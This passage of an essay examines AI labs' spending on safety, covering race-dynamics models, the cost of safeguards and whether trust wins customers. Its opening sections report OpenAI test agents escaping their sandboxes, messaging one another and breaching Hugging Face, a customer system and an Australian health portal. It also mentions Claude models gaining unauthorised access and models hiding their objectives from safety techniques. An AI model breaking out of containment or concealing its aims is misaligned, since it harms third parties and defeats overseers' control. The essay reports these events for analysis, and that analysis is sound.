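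They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the break-in did not involve a flaw in the company's own systems, although early reports had described it as a breach of Modal itself.

The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Many agents already had the required answer but carried on because they wrongly believed OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. The intrusion did not raise their scores.

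OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests without understanding what had happened. Another alert on July 19 led investigators to the breach.

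OpenAI also had safeguards it was not using. It monitored many training runs but not these tests, and it had left off the protections included in customers' versions. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then used evidence from the breach to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

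Anthropic had a similar lapse with a different safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, points out that one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed. Both companies had a safeguard but had not done the routine work of making sure it ran everywhere it should.

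### What OpenAI stopped

The company's two August posts and its later statements give this sequence.

| When it stopped | Work affected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the breach | Frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI soon reopened a limited route, then reviewed each job separately |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training resumed after two weeks |
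| By August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 |
| August | Training and tests of Astra, a new model, that fell short of stricter security rules | Many jobs still on hold on August 18 |
| September | All use of the most capable models | By October 23 OpenAI was describing how it would resume frontier training |

During the first pause, OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly, restricted their internet access and had its own models attack the sandboxes to look for gaps. It also changed its training to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. The company wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount.

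These measures did not prevent another escape. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on September 20 an agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI found a gap in its network restrictions and paused training again. A month later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger containment the company had built for training and testing.

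Anthropic's failures were smaller but also took a lot of work to investigate. In four cases, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, after a setup mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious (Anthropic 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). In mid-August Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By late September, both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

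### How much of the delay came from the breach

OpenAI said it took its August measures because of both the breach and Astra, which had no part in the breach. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets out when OpenAI must add safeguards. That policy already committed the company to pausing development at this level, and OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune (2026) reported.

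The breach seems to have set off the first pause, since Kahn says the pause began in late July, before the Astra finding. Astra probably explains more of what followed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold, so OpenAI would have needed much of the new security even if no agent had ever escaped. In that case, the breach brought forward a delay that was coming anyway, and added the investigation, the disruption to research and the cost of doing the work in a hurry.

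Even if OpenAI had been indifferent to harm outside the company, it would have had to stop some work to regain control of its machines. The agents had crashed a service that researchers relied on, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A laboratory cannot rely on the results of experiments if the models it is testing control the machines. Caution therefore does not explain the whole delay, although OpenAI chose to stop training and the breach did not affect its customer data or products.

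OpenAI seems to have stayed at the frontier despite the delays. Altman said in August that the pause would affect later releases rather than the next ones, and by December a version of Astra was among the strongest models available to the public.

### Comparing a pause with the cost of preventing it

The 20% figure is the only one OpenAI has published on what prevention would have required, but it allows a rough comparison with the losses from the failure. Suppose a laboratory monitors all its research computing, so that work that used to take 100 units of computing now takes 120. With the same chips, its research runs a sixth slower, and in twelve weeks it loses two weeks of research. Monitoring everything therefore saves research time only if it prevents at least two weeks of complete stoppage in every twelve.

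If a laboratory monitors only the riskiest quarter of its computing, its research slows by just under 5%, which adds up to two lost weeks after 42 weeks. On these assumptions, monitoring would not save research time for a laboratory that otherwise faced one two-week pause a year. The laboratory would lose about two and a half weeks a year by monitoring the riskiest quarter, slightly more than it would lose to the pause, and almost nine weeks by monitoring everything.

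The real comparison could favor either side. OpenAI stopped only part of its work for two weeks, and it could use the idle chips for something else. But its largest run waited longer, and staff left other projects to work on security. The calculation also assumes that monitoring prevents the pause, which the September escape gives reason to doubt. Above all, it counts only the laboratory's own research time.

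### Costs that fall on other people

Hugging Face had to find and repair damage that another company's experiment had caused. Governments had to respond as well. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning stricter rules for AI, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

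The political consequences of an accident can therefore be much larger than the damage it does. They can also affect companies that had nothing to do with the accident, because new rules would apply to OpenAI's competitors too. Australia's plans have not yet cost anyone a measurable amount. OpenAI had particular reason to care about officials' goodwill that summer. It was seeking American government approval to release its most powerful model when news of the Modal intrusion broke, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

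Because other people bear part of the loss, a safeguard can be worth its price to society and still lose money for the laboratory. In an invented example, a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 2%. On average, it saves 8% of the loss from a breach each year, which is more than the $20 million cost if that loss is above $250 million. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

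| Laboratory's loss in a breach | Other people's loss | Average yearly saving, laboratory | Average yearly saving, everyone | Is the safeguard worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 24 | 32 | Yes, even for the laboratory alone |
| 100 | 400 | 8 | 40 | Only for society as a whole |
| 100 | 50 | 8 | 12 | No |

In the middle case, a laboratory that considers only its own finances will skip the safeguard, even though society as a whole would gain a net $20 million a year from it. If the law required the laboratory to compensate its victims, a failure would cost it $500 million, which would give it a reason to buy the safeguard. Critics of safety spending are right about measures like the one in the last case, where even a laboratory that cared equally about everyone should spend the money elsewhere.

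The answer also depends heavily on the likelihood of a breach, which nobody knows well. If the safeguard lowered that likelihood by only one percentage point, the total loss from a breach would have to exceed $2 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself. OpenAI's tests in June and July show how a laboratory can misjudge the likelihood. The company had monitors but left them off, which makes sense only if a serious escape seemed very unlikely.

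### Risk that is low because models are limited

An outside assessment of Anthropic bears on how that likelihood may change. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the company's claim that its models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

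Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. The low rating is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic's safety work would hold up with a stronger model, but none of this shows that the work is useless.

When the main reason for thinking a model safe is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, each gain in capability weakens that reason, and safety work has to make up the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model will attempt something catastrophic and a 1% chance that an attempt would succeed. The risk is then one in 10,000. If a later model is just as well aligned but would succeed half the time, the risk rises to one in 200, fifty times as high. To bring it back to one in 10,000, the developer would have to cut the chance of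 an attempt from 1% to 0.02%, or find safeguards that stop nearly all attempts.

Limited ability was already part of the argument a year earlier, when METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. Since then the margin has narrowed. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In November, METR again found the risk of catastrophe low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more of the company's private data. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI automating its own research.

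More capable models raise both the chance of a serious breach and the damage it would do. The $20 million safeguard can therefore become a good investment at the same price, even if it was a poor one for last year's models. The laboratory may still not buy it, because the part of the damage most likely to grow falls on other people.

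## How competition affects spending on safety

Even a laboratory that had to pay for all the damage from a breach might spend too little on safety if it feared that a rival would overtake it. Suppose two evenly matched laboratories compete for a market that will bring $10 billion to whichever releases a new kind of model first. A safeguard costs $20 million and delays the release by two weeks. If only one laboratory adopts it, that laboratory's chance of coming first falls from 50% to 45%, which costs it $500 million on average, 25 times the price of the safeguard. If both adopt it, each still has a 50% chance and pays only the $20 million.

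The numbers are invented, but they show why even a short delay can matter. A company weighs the delay against its lead over rivals, not its budget, so a laboratory two years ahead would lose almost nothing by waiting two weeks.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Complete safety therefore lowers a team's score by 1, and greater capability can raise it by at most *μ*.

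The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, although only the winner chose the risk. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for no benefit. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens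 at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The extra teams make each team less likely to win. A team that will probably lose has little reason to keep its own AI safe, while the advantage it gets from cutting corners is as large as before.

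Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. It can choose a safety level up to the lead divided by *e*. Above that level, the runner-up would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas when *e* is 1.

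| Largest capability (μ) | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

In the last two rows, complete safety sets a team back by only a tenth of the largest possible advantage in skill. Five teams that can see each other's capability still cause a disaster more than a fifth of the time, because the top two are often close in capability. More teams usually mean more danger, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5% as the number of teams goes from two to five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

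The model assumes that safety work always slows a developer down. But some safety training improves an AI system's other abilities, and a developer in a race would do that kind anyway. The model therefore applies only to safety work that does slow development, such as long tests or a pause. It also assumes that there is one winner and that each developer makes a single choice, whereas real developers release one system after another and can change course when they see what a rival does.

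### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

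No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face the same hazard, the rate at which a disaster may occur given that none has occurred yet. The hazard can grow as capability moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate *α* for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* for each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance together at full speed, each firm's profits grow at *α* − *β* a year.

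Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can pace, which means that both advance at speed *g* and stay safe. Their profits then grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). For a firm with discount rate *r*, a stream of profits that starts at 1 and grows at rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*), so

value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race instead, profits grow at the full *α* − *β*, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard *h* lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, which gives

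value of racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

The real hazard may rise during the race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is with the real, changing one. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the bottom of its fraction is no larger. The discount rate cancels, leaving

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. For example, if *α* − *β* = 0.2, profits grow by about 20% a year when both firms race. If safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), the firms give up 0.10 by pacing. Pacing is then worth more to the pair than racing if the effective hazard exceeds 0.10, which is roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year. If *g* is 0.9, the firms give up only 0.02, and a yearly risk of about 2% is enough to make pacing the better choice for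 them.

Faster safety research thus reduces what firms lose by holding back. In this model, it also speeds up AI progress once firms have agreed to pace themselves, because they then advance capability exactly as fast as safety advances. Paced firms gain capability almost twice as fast at *g* = 0.9 as at *g* = 0.5.

### Why firms may race when both would prefer not to

The comparison above shows only which outcome the two firms would choose together. To work out what each firm would do alone, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, situations in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

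The lower cutoff for an equilibrium happens to be the same formula, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Below it, lasting restraint breaks down, because a firm can guarantee itself the value of racing whatever its rival does. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it widens when a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.8, the difference between them is still 0.2, and the cutoffs are as follows.

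| Speed of safety (g) | Pacing is worth more above | Mutual racing can last up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

An effective hazard of 0.50 means a 39% chance of disaster in a year. In the first row, two firms could keep racing at almost that level of risk even though both would be better off pacing.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead should slow down only if it expects its rival to stop racing once they are level. The leader is at the safety threshold, and the rival is racing to catch up. If the leader races too, its future profits are worth 0.345. If it slows until the rival catches up, its future profits are worth 0.340 when both firms then race. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give 0.370 when both then pace themselves instead of racing.

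A leader may pause while safety catches up if capability is only a little above the threshold, but when capability is far above it, waiting takes so long that the leader prefers to race and accept the danger. An agreement that firms would keep today could therefore fail if they delayed it for several years.

The model leaves out two things that would have opposite effects. Its firms ignore harm to anyone else, and they would pace more readily if they cared about it. Safety in the model also advances at a fixed speed at no cost to the firms, whereas real laboratories pay for much of the research themselves, and each would like its rivals to pay instead.

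### What secrecy does to restraint

Laboratories use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that has promised to pace can secretly race during the lag and build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). The rival may start racing when it finds out, but the cheating firm keeps its lead.

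The formula also gives the longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing. With the numbers above, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 25% a year and a constant hazard of 0.12 above the threshold, firms can sustain pacing only if they can hide their work for less than about four months. If the hazard is 0.20, the limit rises to about a year and a half, because cheating is more dangerous for the firm that cheats. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

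Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this, but the teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, and nobody can respond afterwards. When firms choose repeatedly, information also lets them detect cheating, and the expectation of a response discourages it. Frontier laboratories are closer to the second situation as long as no single release settles the race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag by tracking models before release.

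### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between laboratories racing and agreeing on a speed. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Working faster gives each laboratory a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

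| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, any delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one laboratory restrains itself, its two rivals slow down somewhat, but risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the same rule bound all three. Risk also rises with the number of competitors. A race between two laboratories takes almost 28 months and has a 53% chance of catastrophe, while a race among four takes under 15 months and has an 81% chance.

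The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The number of laboratories comes from the same scenario, as does the group's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40%. Gan also assumed that computing doubles every six months, that racing laboratories use 50% of it for capability research and 5% for safety, and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories in the model would choose the 50% for capability research. The 69 months and the other outcomes are the results of running the model with these inputs.

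If a race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, the model cannot explain why laboratories would spend half their computing on research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but the surveys do not cover a takeoff at full speed, which should be riskier.

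The 69-month figure also depends on computing continuing to grow while research almost stops. If computing doubled every six months, the laboratories would end with nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with, which is why a 0.06% share would eventually be enough. The model also leaves out what the public loses by waiting more than four extra years for better AI. It supports the claim that a shared limit works better than one company's restraint, but a government could not use it to decide how long a delay should be.

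In Gan's model, a laboratory under a common rule accepts a month's delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard, the total over the takeoff period, by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Only 0.005 of the difference arises because each laboratory counts just a third of the danger its speed creates. The other 0.075 comes from the prize. Gan set the strength of the prize's incentive to fit the assumed 50% risk, so part of this result is built in. At a risk of 25%, the two causes matter about equally.

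In the most direct test of safety spending, Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing. Racing laboratories respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, the maximum possible. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, and by Gan's formula for arrival dates, the takeoff shortens from 18 months to just under 16. The added safety work makes progress both safer and faster, but the laboratories use up some of the added safety by going faster. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

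### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

Governments can also influence a race through the price of computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models laboratories that buy computing and split it between performance and safety. Cheaper computing lets them put more into both. Whether the result is safer depends on how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves, represented by *θ*.

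If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, lower prices raise safety when *θ* is below 1 and reduce it when *θ* is above 1. For example, if a laboratory doubles its spending on both, the odds that it avoids a disaster rise by 19% at *θ* = 0.5. At *θ* = 2, they fall by 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. The threshold changes with other rates of growth. A low *θ* would describe products that sell only if they are safe, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

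Jensen and colleagues also tested what happens when only one laboratory gets subsidised computing. A modest subsidy can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one makes it safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured laboratory can spend freely on safety. The result for very large subsidies assumes that the prize stays the same size however good the winner's system is. They checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them in general.

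### How people and language models play the game

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds the game could end at any time. The player in front won a large prize but might then lose everything, and this risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

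Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. But after an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round almost doubled. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically weaker. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they need confirmation.

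In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with those people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%, and three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Copies of the same model usually varied far less than people did. An industry that let copies of one model make its decisions might therefore behave more uniformly than one run by people.

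It is doubtful that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the game's state only 22% of the time, and its choices could change when the researchers relabelled the options. The other models may do better, but their rates of Unsafe play are not evidence of how safely they would run a laboratory. The game also differs from the dangers that worry most safety researchers, because a failure in the game hurts only the player who took the risk.

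### From a pause commitment to a voluntary accord

Anthropic once had a rule that could have required it to slow down despite competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

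On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed that firm commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The race models predict the same thing. In Gan's model, however, one laboratory's restraint still lowers the total risk from 75% to 57%, so Anthropic's argument needs a further assumption, such as that the careful company would lose its influence over how others develop AI.

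Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition for its new policy. It wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds regular risk reports and public, nonbinding goals for safety.

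The history of the old policy gives some support to the "race to the top". Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that it introduced its own stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse at a reasonable cost. Rivals copied measures they could afford, but the promise to stop could have cost much more, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to be hardest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's voluntary commitments are worth much.

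Anthropic then sought restraint that would bind its rivals too, calling in June for a verifiable pause. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The signatories did not ask companies to slow down immediately. Amodei argued for pacing in his September essay, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

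The agreement that followed did not limit speed. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Gan describes the accord's four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
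- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text acknowledges that legislation might follow. Free Press Journal (2026) reported that the accord was described as "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

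Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster. The accord could reduce the danger if audits lead companies to do more or better safety work, but Gan's calculations suggest that companies would use part of the improvement to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that auditors who saw unreleased AI models could also help companies trust one another to pace themselves. But rivals would have to learn what the auditors found, and the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

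OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training since the Hugging Face breach, which does not fit a simple race to the bottom. It is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms have a selfish reason to slow down once the danger to their own profits is large enough. But the slowdowns were short and partial, and both companies also needed to fix their own security, so we cannot tell from them whether a leading laboratory would give up its lead.

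### Whom a slowdown would favour

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of pacing, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. A rule that requires costly audits or permission to train is easier for a large company to meet than for a new one. The race models add to this worry because, if fewer competitors mean less danger, a leading laboratory can present its own protection from competition as a safety measure. Armstrong and colleagues even recommend encouraging teams to merge.

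Pacing does not have to preserve the current ranking of companies, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader gives up its advantage by slowing down while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would work in a similar way. However, Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms and does not cover start-ups that have yet to enter the market. Gan thinks competition authorities should distinguish agreements on the speed of research from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that this does not prove that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

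Gan also describes a way to slow development without favouring incumbents. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. Publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

If American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones do not, China may take the lead. Gan's result for one restrained laboratory suggests that safety would also improve only modestly, because the others would keep racing. This is a strong argument against a long American pause with no agreement, but a weaker one against using part of an existing lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader can choose more safety only because it is ahead, and a leader that uses none of its lead for safety is no safer than one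 in a tie. If the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, a single one-month delay would leave most of it intact.

Keeping advanced chips from Chinese laboratories might give American ones more time. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, this resembles a subsidy to one side, which makes the race safer if the advantage is very large but can make it more dangerous if the advantage is small. The alternative is an agreement that binds both countries. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, both governments could have a selfish interest in pacing. Hidden work would be a harder problem for them, though, because neither could easily place evaluators inside the other's laboratories.

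## Whether trusted AI products win more users

A laboratory that pays for safeguards its rivals skip can still gain an advantage if customers give it more business as a result. The trust claim depends on customers doing this, which requires them to be able to tell a careful company's product from a careless one's.

### Paying for quality that buyers cannot check

The economist George Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Owners of used cars know how good their cars are, but buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of $2,000, the average car on sale is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers refuse. At $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw them,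 and the average remaining car is worth only $1,125 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on sale is worth less to a buyer than it costs, so nobody buys.

A company that spends heavily on AI safeguards has higher costs than a careless rival, but it can't charge more if customers can't see the difference.

Reputation can solve the problem when customers find out about quality after they buy. Carl Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out when it does. Suppose a product costs *c* to make well and *c₀* to make at the lowest quality the law allows. A company with a good name sells it at price *p*. It can keep its standards and earn *p* − *c* every year, or secretly cut corners and earn *p* − *c₀* until customers find out and leave. If they find out after a year and the interest rate is *r*, keeping standards pays only when

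p ≥ c + r × (c − c₀)

So customers have to pay enough above the cost of careful work to make the company's reputation worth more than the money it would save by cheating. If customers take *T* years to discover the cheating, *r* becomes (1 + *r*)^*T* − 1 in the same calculation. The table shows the lowest price at which careful work is at least as profitable as cheating when careful work costs 100 and careless work costs 80.

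| Time until customers find out | Price needed at 10% interest | Price needed at 25% interest |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 100.2 | 100.4 |
| One year | 102 | 105 |
| Five years | 112 | 141 |
| Twenty years | 215 | 1,815 |

The higher interest rate could apply to a laboratory that expects a rival to overtake it soon and so puts little value on its future sales.

Customers notice some faults quickly. A programmer whose assistant calls a function that doesn't exist finds out when the program fails to run, so a company can charge for reliability with only a tiny premium. Protection against catastrophe belongs at the bottom of the table. A bank that uses a chatbot for its correspondence will never learn whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen, unless someone uses it to make one. No customer would pay 18 times a product's cost for that protection.

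Shapiro's formula also shows how law can make reputation more effective. If regulators ban the most careless products, so that the cheapest legal version costs 90 instead of 80, every premium in the table halves. With a five-year delay and 25% interest, the price needed falls from 141 to about 121. Such a minimum standard would make it cheaper for a company to compete on safety above the minimum.

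AI sellers, unlike the sellers of Akerlof's used cars, may not know the quality of their own product, which makes a reputation harder to build. In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in it that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". A company in that position can honestly advertise its efforts but cannot promise that they will succeed.

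### Anthropic's share of the business market

Anthropic is the obvious company for testing whether trusted AI products win more users. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the company had set out to show "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially".

By late 2025, Anthropic's focus on safety appeared to have won it business customers. *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (Kahn, 2025) reported two estimates of how businesses divide their use of AI models, one from the investment firm Menlo Ventures and the other from the bank HSBC.

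| Estimate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, summer 2025, by use of models | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| HSBC, November 2025, by total spending on AI | 40% | 29% | 22% |

OpenAI objected to the first estimate because Menlo has invested in Anthropic and had surveyed few people. Menlo surveyed about 150 technical managers. If we treat the percentages as simple shares of 150 answers, the seven-point lead has a margin of error of about twelve points, so the survey alone could not establish who was ahead. HSBC's estimate shows a larger gap in the same direction.

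OpenAI also said it had a million paying business customers, compared with Anthropic's 330,000. Both companies could be right, since HSBC's figures would mean that Anthropic's average customer spends about four times as much as OpenAI's.

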